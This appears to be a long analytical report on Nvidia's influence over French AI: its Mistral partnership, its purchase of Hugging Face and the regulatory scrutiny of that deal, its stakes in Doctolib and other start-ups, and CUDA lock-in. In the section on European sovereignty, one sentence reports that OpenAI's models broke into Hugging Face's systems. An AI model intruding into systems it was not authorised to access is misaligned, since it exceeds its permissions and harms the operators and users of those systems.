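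A French ministry can summarise letters or fill in forms with a model some way behind the frontier without anyone noticing, but it needs a model closer to the frontier to look for security flaws. For security work, France may have to choose between a closed American model, which Washington can cut off, and a Chinese open-weight one. The Chinese model would be the more sovereign choice by some definitions, since a French operator could run it without sending any data to China, but many officials would still refuse to trust it.

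Mistral and Nvidia have built models together since 2024. In July of that year they released Mistral NeMo, a small open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 3,072 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers whose first project was a base model that Mistral and Nvidia would develop jointly. The model was to be a foundation for Nvidia's Nemotron series.

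The two companies also worked on making Mistral Large 3 run well on Nvidia's machines. The model has 675 billion parameters, which take up about 1,350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Mistral published a compressed version in an Nvidia format that uses roughly half a byte per parameter, or about 340 gigabytes in total. A single server with eight GPUs can hold that, so a large hospital could run it. The newest Nvidia chips handle this format directly. Anyone may convert the parameters for AMD's chips, but that takes work, while the Nvidia version is available at release. A French model that anyone can download and use for free can therefore still be easiest to run on Nvidia's hardware.

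### What Nvidia is buying

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. It began as a chat app for teenagers and became an online library of AI models. A developer uploads a model to a page that also shows its description, licence and earlier versions. Other people can try the model there, discuss it, download it or publish an adapted version. Programmers usually get the files without visiting the page, by typing the model's name into code that uses Hugging Face's free software. The company makes money from paid services, such as running models for customers on Nvidia GPUs.

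In Nvidia's announcement, Huang said that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that over 200,000 companies used it. Nvidia is the largest contributor, with more than 500 models.

The price is $12,930,300,000, or about €11.13 billion. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that about $11.9 billion of this goes to Hugging Face's investors. Up to $1 billion more, in shares, is meant to keep employees who move to Nvidia. This is why some headlines put the price at $11.9 billion and others at nearly $13 billion. Estrada puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

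The paid hosting alone hardly justifies the price, which works out at about $720 for each registered user, most of whom pay nothing. Nvidia is buying a place in the daily work of almost everyone who builds on open models, and no comparable platform is for sale. A failed purchase would do it little financial harm, since Morningstar's *Nvidia* calls the deal financially immaterial to a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia has also guaranteed computing deals for some of its customers, and Fortune suggests that Hugging Face could help it find users for capacity that would otherwise be left over.

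In 2025 Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia because such a large shareholder might influence its decisions, according to Qiaeru's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Delangue called Huang and offered him the whole company. Taha reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (2026) that Delangue now says he wants to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". All three founders are staying.

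Huang promised that developers wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. He also said the platform would keep supporting rival chips and clouds and accepting models from every developer.

The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. On 28 October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt its rivals. The department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct for years, including its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC also confirmed the new inquiry, but not the specific questions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). An inquiry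 is an early step that may not lead to a lawsuit to stop the deal, and the department told reporters that it would keep prioritizing the advance of AI.

The French competition authorities have a separate investigation into Nvidia. The European Commission may find it harder to review the sale than the deal's size suggests. It automatically reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales of more than €250 million, or more than €100 million under an alternative test. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €130 million, so it fails the main test and very probably the alternative. A member state with the right powers could still refer the deal to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and the Commission approved it.

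### Does the sale help or harm European sovereignty?

Ossowski is hopeful about the sale. Europeans who can't afford to train their own models can take open ones from Hugging Face, host them locally and rely less on companies that keep data outside the EU. With Nvidia's money, the platform could host more models and run more reliably. It could also improve its security, which became urgent in July, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. About half of its employees work in Paris, and the retention money gives them a reason to stay.

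Most of these benefits come from open models, though, which Europeans already had when Hugging Face was independent. The sale adds money, but it is unclear how badly the platform needed it. Estrada reports that the company said it was close to making a profit, while Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told Axios that it "likely needs deeper pockets" to grow.

French critics are angry about who paid for the company's rise and who will profit from it. Qiaeru complains that Paris helped nurture Hugging Face and that a public supercomputer trained its work, so France supplied "everything but the money". In 2022 Hugging Face led an international project that used the supercomputer, Jean Zay, to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was open, though, so French taxpayers and everyone else still have it. When a sale was still hypothetical, a critic at Souveraine Tech wrote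 that founders who build a company on words like openness, Europe and sovereignty take on a responsibility by doing so. That is a reasonable moral complaint, but no French or European buyer seems to have offered anything close to $12.9 billion.

Hugging Face was also less French than outraged critics of the sale imply. It was legally based in New York, so the CLOUD Act and American export controls already applied to it. The platform remains under American law, but the sale affects Europeans in other ways because it makes an independent company part of a supplier on which almost all its users depend.

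Nvidia could favour its own products without breaking its promise. Huang said that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips, but a platform can put one supplier's button at the top of the page, or make its models run better on one company's chips than on another's. He also promised continued support for rival chips, so an open attack on AMD would embarrass him or his successor. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that all these commitments appear in a blog post. They have no end date and no outside monitor, and the man who signed the post has since left the company.

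noze compares the deal with Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British company whose chip designs are in nearly every mobile phone. In 2020 Nvidia promised to keep selling Arm's designs to its own competitors on fair terms. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU doubted it, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022. Arm's customers were large companies that lobbied hard against the sale, while most users of Hugging Face are individuals who pay nothing. They may find it harder to be heard.

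Nvidia still has a good reason to keep its word. The fund manager Michael Monaghan told Axios that neutrality keeps developers on the platform, and without them Nvidia would have wasted its money. This should protect users against outright exclusion. It does less to prevent a gradual tilt toward Nvidia, because users are unlikely to leave over small changes such as the order of buttons.

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects that owning Hugging Face will let Nvidia see which models and datasets its customers are downloading, weeks before the press notices a trend. Nvidia could use this to plan its chips, which seems harmless, or to decide which start-ups to buy. A French company that competes with a company Nvidia has invested in might not want Nvidia to know which models its engineers are testing.

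US government restrictions are a further worry. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia has warned investors that governments might restrict open-source AI and models of Chinese origin. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, a French factory that had already downloaded one could keep using it but would have to look elsewhere for updates. An independent Hugging Face would have faced the same order. Nvidia has more lawyers to contest it, but also far more to lose by doing so, because the US government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips.

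The sale therefore looks like a moderate loss for European sovereignty. Europe keeps the models and probably the jobs, but loses an intermediary that had no stake in which chips people used. A competition authority could repair some of the damage by making Huang's promises legally binding and appointing someone to check that they are kept, and European governments should ask for this.

### Could someone copy Hugging Face?

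Delangue replies to such worries that anyone can fork the code, meaning copy it and develop it separately. This is true of the software programmers install on their own machines. Hugging Face publishes its main library, Transformers, under a licence that lets anyone change and redistribute it. If Nvidia made the library worse, volunteers or a French research institute could immediately continue from the last good version. But the software behind the website is mostly private, so a competitor would have to write its own.

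People can also copy the models, as far as their licences permit. If the 3 million models averaged 10 gigabytes each, they would fill 30,000 terabytes, and storing them at €20 per terabyte a month would cost €7.2 million a year. Storing only the thousand most useful models, at 200 gigabytes each, would cost about €50,000 a year. Downloads would add to the bill, since 10,000 downloads of one 200-gigabyte model come to 2,000 terabytes of traffic. These averages are rough and invented, but the French state could easily pay for a reserve copy.

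A copy of Hugging Face would not come with its users. Developers publish on the site to reach the 18 million people who look there, and those people come for what the developers publish. Without them, a copy would have the same features but nobody to answer questions or report faults. The state can buy the storage, but it can't order a laboratory in Beijing or Seattle to upload its next model to a French website.

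A default setting also works in Nvidia's favour. noze points out that the address of Hugging Face's own servers is written into the library's code, and calls the platform the single hub of the open-weight world. A programmer can override the address with one line to download from elsewhere, and a careful company could do this for all its machines in a morning. But many tutorials and programs use the standard address, and most people never change a default that works.

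China shows that a second hub is possible. The government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so developers there use copies of the site or ModelScope, a similar platform from Alibaba. But those developers had no choice, and China has a huge home market and many of the best open models. Europeans can still use Hugging Face for free, so a European copy would probably attract few visitors until something went wrong with the original.

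A reserve copy would still be worth having even if hardly anyone visited it, because it would protect French users against sudden removals, the danger they could do least about once it happened. It would not stop Nvidia from seeing what people download or influencing what they see first. Delangue's answer works for the files, but anyone can have those for free, so they are not what Nvidia is paying $12.9 billion for.

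### The Franco-German research initiative

A more ambitious response would be to create open models in Europe. On 13 October Macron welcomed Nvidia's promise to support "our Franco-German initiative" for open research. In the posts quoted by Lecourrier.vn and others, he did not name the initiative or give an amount. France and Germany had started several initiatives that year that fit the description.

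Two national research institutes, Inria in France and DFKI in Germany, formally agreed on 18 June to set up a joint AI centre. It will work on secure and trustworthy AI and is open to industry partners. A month later the two governments met at Brühl, near Cologne, and agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, space, nuclear fusion and quantum technology, according to *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026).

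The most likely candidate is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit research laboratory based on open science, which is the closest match to Macron's words. Its seven founding states are France, Germany, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. If Macron meant EFAI in October, either a Franco-German plan gained five members in seven weeks or he was using shorthand for a larger group. No official has publicly linked EFAI to his October remarks.

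EFAI is meant for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. It will explore approaches beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and its founders hope it will lead to start-ups. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

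EFAI's first round of funding exceeds €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The Élysée names two partners, Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, Nvidia's American rival. Nvidia could be among the others, but no public amount has followed the promise it made in October. For comparison, the $1 billion that Nvidia set aside to keep Hugging Face's staff is worth about €860 million, slightly more than the private partners have promised EFAI over five years.

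On the same tour, Nvidia did name a sum in Britain, offering $250 million of computing over five years for research on AI safety. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the offer consists of access through Nvidia's cloud partners and that the parties had not yet agreed to anything. Nvidia could easily make a similar offer to EFAI, which would also teach another group of young researchers to work with Nvidia's tools.

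The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public machines. This equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, fewer than the 18,000 in Mistral's first phase. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens about 60 times a year. That is generous for researchers who want to try many ideas, but not enough to match the largest training runs of the American companies, which use far more chips for a single model.

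AMD's money gives EFAI a reason to develop its software for more than one kind of chip, and France's newer public supercomputers would suit that work. But Europe's most powerful public machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, enough to supply twice the promised hours. If Germany provides a large share of the computing, much of EFAI's research will run on Nvidia hardware regardless of what Nvidia gives.

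## Nvidia as an investor in French companies

None of Nvidia's four new French stakes gives it control, and it will not have a seat on Doctolib's board. But Nvidia will own part of companies that it also supplies, so it can gain both when they buy chips and when their shares rise.

### What a minority stake gives

A start-up raises money by selling new shares. If an investor buys existing shares instead, the money goes to the seller, not the company. Doctolib plans to spend Nvidia's money on hiring, so at least part of the deal must involve new shares.

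Suppose Nvidia paid €120 million for new shares in Doctolib, which was valued at €3.6 billion in spring 2026. Doctolib would then be worth €3.72 billion, and Nvidia would own 3.2% of it. If someone later bought Doctolib for €10 billion, Nvidia would receive about €323 million, or less if Doctolib had issued more shares in the meantime. The €120 million is invented, but close to the average Nvidia would have paid if its $2 billion covered all 14 of its recent European stakes.

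A shareholder with 3% of the votes decides very little. In a société anonyme, the usual legal form for large French companies, blocking a change to the company's statutes takes more than a third of the votes. Start-ups tend to choose a looser form in which founders and investors write most of the rules, so a small shareholder can negotiate rights that its votes alone would not give it. *Nvidia et Doctolib* (Fernandez, 2026) lists the usual ones: an observer at board meetings, extra information, a veto over certain transactions, and commercial commitments. By 21 October, neither company had disclosed whether Nvidia has any of these rights. Nvidia has no board seat, but it could still have an observer, who can hear everything the directors hear but cannot vote.

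Information about a company may be more useful to Nvidia than voting rights. A shareholder who sees the company's hiring plans and product schedule can estimate how much computing power it will need in two years and who might supply it.

Owning a stake in a company gives an investor no right to the company's property. Doctolib's code and databases belong to Doctolib, and data protection law applies to it in the same way whoever its shareholders are.

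### Doctolib's plans

According to FrenchWeb's *Nvidia investit dans DOCTOLIB* (2026), Doctolib started thirteen years ago. It makes its money from subscriptions paid by health professionals. About 580,000 of them now use it, as do 100 million patients in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. The 50 million users in the French agency's report are probably only those in France.

Investors valued the company at €5.8 billion in 2022, but by last spring its valuation had fallen 38% to €3.6 billion. Nvidia is buying after that fall, at a price the two companies have not disclosed.

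Doctolib's chief executive, Niox-Château, says the money will speed up recruitment and therefore the development of the company's own models, according to Journal du Net's *Nvidia entre au capital de Doctolib pour soutenir l'IA souveraine en santé* (2026). Doctolib is working on a personal health assistant for patients and on assistants that help carers with administrative and clinical tasks. Lecourrier.vn reports that the carers' assistants are a priority for 2027 and 2028.

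The clinical tasks are harder because, under EU law, software that helps diagnose or treat patients generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe before selling it. This takes time and brings in no revenue in the meantime, so Doctolib would benefit from an investor who can wait.

*NVIDIA investiert in Doctolib und beschleunigt KI-Entwicklung* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Doctolib had already used Nvidia's technology for a year before the announcement and will now get extra help with training its models. This help could matter as much as the money, because few engineers in Europe have trained a large model across hundreds of GPUs, and Nvidia employs many of those who have. They will naturally solve Doctolib's problems with Nvidia's tools, which will make it harder for Doctolib to change supplier later.

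### The dispute over patients' data

In August 2026 Doctolib launched a scientific research programme that uses its users' personal data. The stated aim is to use AI to improve patients' paths through the health system. The programme provoked an outcry, notably from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's main human rights league.

Doctolib had already moved towards research by joining P4DP, a platform that pools primary care data, as the college of French general practice teachers, CNGE (2025), reported the previous October. Jean-Urbain Hubau, who runs Doctolib in France, said then that pooling such data was essential to understanding how the health system works, and that Doctolib's users could contribute to research "in a secure framework". The August programme is Doctolib's own, and the company also sells AI products.

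That difference matters in law. The EU's data protection regulation forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and explicit consent and scientific research are two of the exceptions. The same records could help researchers study how long diabetics wait for an eye examination, or help train an assistant that Doctolib then sells to the patients' doctors. Few patients would mind the study, but some may object to the assistant. Researchers can answer that a study limited to volunteers would miss many of the old, the poor and the very ill, whose care most needs improving. This is a strong argument for using everyone's records in public-interest research, but a much weaker one for using them to develop products.

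Nvidia had no known part in the programme, which began two months before its investment. But Niox-Château then promised an AI trained on "our data", and did not say whether that includes patients' records from the programme. Doctolib could calm much of the argument by answering that question.

On the public evidence, Nvidia gets no access to patients' files. Doctolib says that it alone controls the health data and that it stores them in the EU or Britain, depending on national rules. Fernandez checked Doctolib's privacy documentation from July and found that its certified hosts include Amazon's European cloud company and S3NS, the Thales venture that runs on Google's technology. The French company Eviden keeps one of the encryption keys in France. Nvidia appears neither as a host nor as a data processor.

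Amazon is therefore a greater concern for people worried about American access to French medical records than a shareholder with a few per cent, which has no data to hand over. Amazon stores some of Doctolib's data and is subject to the CLOUD Act, though the encryption limits what it could hand over in readable form.

The planned technical help deserves more attention than the shares. Engineers who repair a failed training run sometimes need to look at the data that made it fail. Models can also memorise fragments of their training text, so a copy of the parameters could contain parts of real patients' files. Doctolib can prevent both problems by keeping Nvidia's staff away from real records and treating its trained models as confidential. These safeguards would belong in the service contract, which the companies have not published.

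### Pigment, Genesis AI and Entalpic

Nvidia has disclosed even less about the other three deals. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia investit dans quatre startups françaises, dont Doctolib et Pigment* reports that Nvidia concluded agreements to take the stakes. That is firmer than a declaration of interest, but it doesn't mean Nvidia has paid.

Two days after Huang resigned, EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s French investment pledges remain intact, Varza says* (2026) quoted Roxanne Varza of Station F, the large start-up campus in Paris. Two of the four companies are Station F start-ups and another is a partner. Varza said she had heard little fear among founders that Nvidia would withdraw, and that "to our knowledge, none of that is being pulled off the table". She gave no amounts or payment dates, and she was speaking from the start-ups' side, not for Nvidia.

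The three companies would use the money differently. Pigment, the most mature of them, makes software for forecasting sales, budgets and staffing, and raised $145 million in 2024. Software companies of this kind spend most of their money on engineers and sales staff, so Pigment will probably never be a big buyer of computing power. It matters to Nvidia more as a way of getting AI into large companies' daily work.

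Genesis AI raised $105 million in 2025. It trains robots partly in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise the same movement at once, which takes a lot of GPU time. Its founders come from a project that built an open-source physics simulator, and Nvidia also makes physics simulators. Nvidia is therefore investing in a customer that could have become a competitor in robot software.

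Entalpic has raised far less money than the other two. Its first round, in 2024, raised €8.5 million, so even an investment that is small for Nvidia could transform the company. In its field, chemists traditionally predict how a new material will behave by calculating the interactions of its electrons, which can take a computer days for one candidate. A generative model can propose candidates and a second model can estimate their properties in seconds, so only the best few need the slow calculations and laboratory tests.

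### Nvidia's earlier French holdings

In an older blog post, Nvidia says it supports young companies in three ways: direct investments by the corporation, a venture capital arm called NVentures, and Inception, a programme that helps start-ups and introduces them to other investors. It says the aim is to support companies that use its technologies. Le Monde Informatique names Alice & Bob, Gradium and Scintil Photonics among the French companies Nvidia had backed before October 2026. Others include Mistral, Hugging Face and AMI Labs, the Paris company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

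| Company | Activity | When Nvidia invested | Size of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform for AI models | August 2023 | $235 million |
| Mistral | AI models and cloud | June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt |
| Mistral | AI models and cloud | September 2025 | €1.7 billion |
| Scintil Photonics | Laser chips for links between GPUs | September 2025 | $58 million |
| AMI Labs | Research on new kinds of AI model | March 2026 | About $1 billion |
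| Alice & Bob | Quantum computers | Before October 2026 | No figure for Nvidia's round |
| Gradium | Voice AI | Before October 2026 | No figure for Nvidia's round |

The last column gives what all the investors paid together. Nvidia's own contribution is unknown in every case, but the figures for Mistral limit how large its stake can be. In September 2025 ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised, which left €400 million for everyone else. Mistral was then worth €11.7 billion, so Nvidia can't have bought more than 3.4% of it in that round. In June 2024 Mistral sold about 8% of its shares to a group of investors that included Nvidia. Nvidia's total stake is therefore probably a few per cent. ASML's purchase gave it about 11% and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

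This small stake is separate from the "multi-billion-dollar partnership" that Free Malaysia Today reported in June 2025. The partnership is about building computing capacity, and most of the money in it goes from Mistral to Nvidia. Mistral's €722 million bank loan for the GB300 chips is by itself nearly twice the most that Nvidia could have paid for shares in the 2025 round.

Scintil could supply Nvidia rather than buy from it, since Scintil's lasers could go into the equipment that links Nvidia's chips. France would welcome having Nvidia depend on a French company.

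### When France screens foreign investors

French law lets the economy minister block some foreign investments. An investor from outside the EU needs approval before taking control of a French company in a sensitive activity, or before its share of the votes in one passes 25%. The threshold is 10% for companies listed on the stock market. Sensitive activities include defence, public health, and research on critical technologies such as AI, robotics, semiconductors and quantum computing. The minister can also approve a deal with conditions, such as requiring the company to keep its research in France. A deal that goes ahead without the required approval is void.

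Nvidia's four new French holdings are all unlisted, so the 25% threshold applies. To reach it in Doctolib by buying new shares at the spring valuation of €3.6 billion, Nvidia would have to pay €1.2 billion (1.2 ÷ (3.6 + 1.2) = 25%). That is about 70% of the $2 billion it promised for the whole of Europe, so it hardly seems possible. The Doctolib deal almost certainly falls outside the rules, although millions of patients rely on the company's service.

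It is easier to buy a large stake in a very young company. Nvidia could reach 25% of a start-up valued at €60 million by investing €20 million. Entalpic works with AI and could well count as sensitive, so its deal is the most likely of the four to have needed approval. Genesis AI also works on listed technologies, but it is partly American and the screening covers only French entities. Pigment's budgeting software is hard to describe as critical. The ministry does not normally announce its reviews, so the public might not know if it had carried one out.

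These rules are based on voting rights, but Nvidia's influence comes mainly from sales. An investor that owns 3% of a company and supplies every chip in its data centre needs no permission, while a pension fund with 26% and no commercial interest does. Merger control leaves a similar gap, since it usually applies only when someone takes control. In an opinion of June 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, expressed concern about large technology companies' minority stakes in AI firms, particularly Nvidia's investment in the American cloud company CoreWeave. It also proposed that companies disclose more about such stakes. That would be a sensible remedy here, because shareholders' agreements and purchase contracts would show most of what the public needs to know.

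### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds companies that then buy its products. This is legal, and the sales are real if the customer receives and uses the chips. The worry is that the supplier's revenue makes demand look stronger than it would be without the supplier's money. Basu reports that investors have begun to examine Nvidia for this reason.

The sum that returns depends on three shares: how much of the investment the company spends on compute (c), how much of that pays for hardware rather than electricity, buildings and staff (h), and how much of the hardware is Nvidia's (n). Suppose Nvidia invests €100 million in a company that spends half of it on compute. If 60% of that pays for hardware and 70% of the hardware is Nvidia's, then:

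€100 million × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = €21 million

So 21% comes back as sales, and Nvidia still owns the shares. The table applies the same formula to other kinds of company. All the percentages are invented.

| Type of company | c | h | n | Returns as sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
| Business software company | 10% | 60% | 70% | About 4% |
| Cloud company that rents out GPUs | 95% | 70% | 90% | About 60% |

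Several things would lower the real share. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud causes no new sale until the cloud needs more machines, and it may pick a cloud that runs on Google's or AMD's chips. Some of the purchases would also have happened without the investment. Doctolib was already using Nvidia's technology, so if half of its spending would have happened anyway, the real share would be 10.5% instead of 21%.

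Debt, by contrast, raises the share of Nvidia's investment that returns to it as sales. Suppose the cloud company in the table adds €300 million of bank loans to Nvidia's €100 million and spends all €400 million in the same proportions. Nvidia would sell it about €240 million of equipment, more than twice what it invested. A shareholders' agreement that obliges the company to buy from Nvidia can also raise the share. A successful start-up also keeps buying chips with revenue from its customers long after it has spent Nvidia's investment.

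Nvidia's stakes in French companies such as Entalpic are too small to inflate its revenue meaningfully. If 21% of the whole $2 billion for Europe returned to Nvidia as sales, that would be $420 million, or about 0.2% of the roughly $214 billion in annual revenue implied by press estimates of its sovereign AI business. The serious question about circular demand concerns the cloud companies and AI laboratories in which Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars.

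### Growth capital or customer recruitment?

French founders have good reasons to take Nvidia's money. French AI companies raised €1.9 billion from venture capitalists in 2024, so a €120 million investment would equal 6% of that total. European funds can usually finance a start-up's first years but struggle to supply the hundreds of millions it needs later, so companies at that stage often turn to American investors. Doctolib would probably have had some American shareholders even without Nvidia, but a financial investor couldn't have also sent engineers, as Nvidia did.

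Nvidia's backing may attract other investors, too. Nvidia sells to most of the AI industry and can see which companies are making serious use of their machines, so its decision to invest gives others some information about a company. Investors may also expect Nvidia's partners to get chips sooner in a shortage.

The signal is far from reliable, though. A list of Nvidia's European investments, republished by BeBeez, includes the German company Aleph Alpha, which raised $100 million in June 2023 from investors including Nvidia. Aleph Alpha was then building its own large language model and was one of Germany's hopes for sovereign AI. Despite its prestigious investors, it still had to compete with far richer laboratories, and it later gave up that ambition and turned to software that helps businesses and local governments use AI.

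One reason for scepticism is how well the chosen companies suit Nvidia's own business. *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (Butcher, 2026) describes Nvidia's British investments from the same week. Foresight sells software that helps developers build data centres faster, and Riverlane has worked on using GPUs to correct errors in quantum computers. A companion piece, *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* (Butcher, 2026), argues that Nvidia needs to "seed growth" for its products in Europe because Washington keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China. Nvidia took part in 14 European funding rounds in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

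FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026) presents the French deals as part of a method Huang had used elsewhere. He starts from a national ambition, finds local partners to fund and run it, and offers Nvidia's technology to achieve it. In Saudi Arabia the ambition was to diversify away from oil, with up to 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure planned. In South Korea it was manufacturing, with more than 260,000 GPUs, and in Europe it is sovereignty. Nvidia also takes stakes in French companies that have a use for the machines.

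Both accounts can be true of the same deal, since an investment can help a company and also help Nvidia sell its products. A useful test is whether the company could still choose another supplier, and the four companies differ on this. Doctolib has subscribers, a large staff and experience with several clouds, so it can bargain. Genesis AI and Entalpic are still choosing the tools they will build everything else on, and a young company with free help from Nvidia's engineers has little reason to try AMD's tools. For these two, Nvidia's stake could shape a choice that will be expensive to reverse.

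Even so, the deals look better for France than no deals, because French companies get capital that domestic investors were not supplying on this scale and, under the known terms, keep control. The government could ask in return that they publish any obligation to buy Nvidia's products, and this disclosure would harm no one if the contracts contain no such obligation.

### CoreWeave and the autumn sell-off

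An investor that is also a company's main supplier is least dependable when the whole industry is short of money. CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia's GPUs and rents them to AI developers. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, and in September 2025 it promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. By the time Huang reached Berlin in October 2026, CoreWeave's shares and bonds had fallen sharply, and Basu reports fears that CoreWeave and similar companies might struggle to repay their debts.

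The worry extended beyond companies that rent out GPUs. Basu writes that Wall Street feared an AI bubble and increasingly doubted whether AI's promise could justify its costs.

A falling bond price hurts a company that has to keep borrowing. A bond that pays $8 a year yields 8% when it trades at $100. If the price drops to $80, the yield rises to 10%, and new lenders will want about the same rate. The company then orders fewer chips. Nvidia loses sales, and its shares in the company lose value at the same time. An ordinary venture fund that owned part of CoreWeave would lose money only on the shares.

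Around 2000, Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers lent young network operators money to buy the makers' equipment. When the operators failed, the makers lost both the loans and the customers. Nvidia's French stakes are safer for everyone than such loans because they are shares, so a start-up that runs into trouble does not have to pay Nvidia back.

Of the French companies, Mistral is the most exposed to expensive credit. It needs €6–10 billion for its planned 200 megawatts. If it borrowed €5 billion of that and interest rates for AI companies rose by two percentage points, it would pay an extra €100 million a year. It benefited from raising its €3 billion of new capital and preselling computing capacity before the autumn sell-off.

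Doctolib could slow development of its assistants and rely mainly on doctors' subscriptions. Genesis AI and Entalpic have much less income and will probably need another funding round within a few years. If the market is still weak then, they will be asking Nvidia to invest again while its own sales are under pressure.

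## How far France depends on Nvidia

Nvidia's shares in French companies matter less than its sales to them. Mistral could find another investor to replace a shareholder with a few per cent, but it would struggle to replace the maker of all the GPUs it is known to have bought. Basu's warning that countries may end up more reliant on one American company rests on four premises:

1. French AI projects run mostly on Nvidia's chips.
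2. Changing to another maker's chips is expensive.
3. Nvidia or the US government could restrict the supply.
4. No substitute would arrive in time.

All four claims are at least partly true. Together they show that France depends on Nvidia, but not that buying from Nvidia makes France more dependent overall. Establishing that would also require comparing the purchases with what French users would do without the GPUs, and most would rent an American model or cloud.

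### Nvidia's share of French machines

Measured by power, Nvidia's chips account for well over 90% of the capacity in service that French operators have disclosed. Mistral's site and the Jean Zay supercomputer, which run on Nvidia's chips, together draw up to about 47 megawatts, while AMD's chips in the Adastra supercomputer draw about 1 megawatt. The telecoms group Orange publishes no such figure, but TechInformed reported in June 2025 that Orange had joined Nvidia's network of cloud partners and was using Nvidia GPUs for its business cloud and its AI assistant. When the Alice Recoque supercomputer opens, AMD's share will rise to roughly a fifth, or a tenth if one also counts the first 60 megawatts at Béthune.

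These figures leave out the American clouds in France, which may use chips that Google or Amazon designed. They also leave out planned capacity, which matters more. Investors have promised ten gigawatts, of which less than 1% has been installed, so France could still choose other chips. But Nvidia is a partner in the Fouju campus, and banks that lend money for chips will prefer Nvidia's because most tenants already know how to use them. Unless someone makes an effort to change this, most of the ten gigawatts will probably run on Nvidia chips too.

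### How CUDA keeps customers

Programmers usually build neural networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which is free and works with several makers' chips, and rarely write instructions for the GPU themselves. To multiply two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel, a short routine that divides the job among the chip's arithmetic units. On Nvidia's GPUs, kernels come from the CUDA libraries or are written with CUDA's programming tools. A good kernel cuts the tables into blocks that just fit the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. A kernel tuned this closely to one chip may run slowly on another, or not at all.

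Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and provides it free of charge. Researchers tend to publish new methods with CUDA kernels first because most of their readers have Nvidia GPUs. Those readers buy Nvidia GPUs partly because new methods work on them first.

Nvidia's networking equipment also makes it harder to switch to another maker's GPUs. Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell cabinet with its own links, called NVLink, which are fast enough for software to treat the cabinet almost as one machine. AMD's GPUs can't plug into it. An operator can run separate AMD cabinets and serve some customers from each type, but training one model across both is so awkward that hardly anyone tries. Engineers who have spent years repairing Nvidia clusters would also have to learn to recognise the faults of another maker's machines.

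Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's involves five steps:

1. Engineers load the parameters. These are only numbers, so this is quick, though a version in Nvidia's compressed format needs converting.
2. They replace the CUDA kernels. AMD's own platform, ROCm, has equivalents for the common ones and a tool that translates CUDA code. Engineers have to rewrite the rest.
3. They divide the model among the machines again, because a division that suits 72 closely linked GPUs won't suit a server with eight.
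4. They test the answers. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and the differences can build up.
5. They tune the software until each chip does enough work to justify its price.

If a customer only wants to run a popular open-weight model, other people have already done most of this work, and a competent team might need days or weeks for the rest. Training is harder because it uses more kernels and more machines at once, and a subtle error may show up only after weeks of computing.

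Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so a large developer can manage without CUDA. AI coding agents are also making it cheaper to switch, since they can write a kernel, measure its speed and try again. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the customer's size. Suppose AMD's chips cost 20% less for the same performance. A hospital that would have spent €2 million with Nvidia would save €400,000, but three engineers to manage the switch for a year would cost €450,000, so it would stay with Nvidia. Mistral, spending the €722 million it borrowed in March, would save €144 million and might pay €20 million for engineers.

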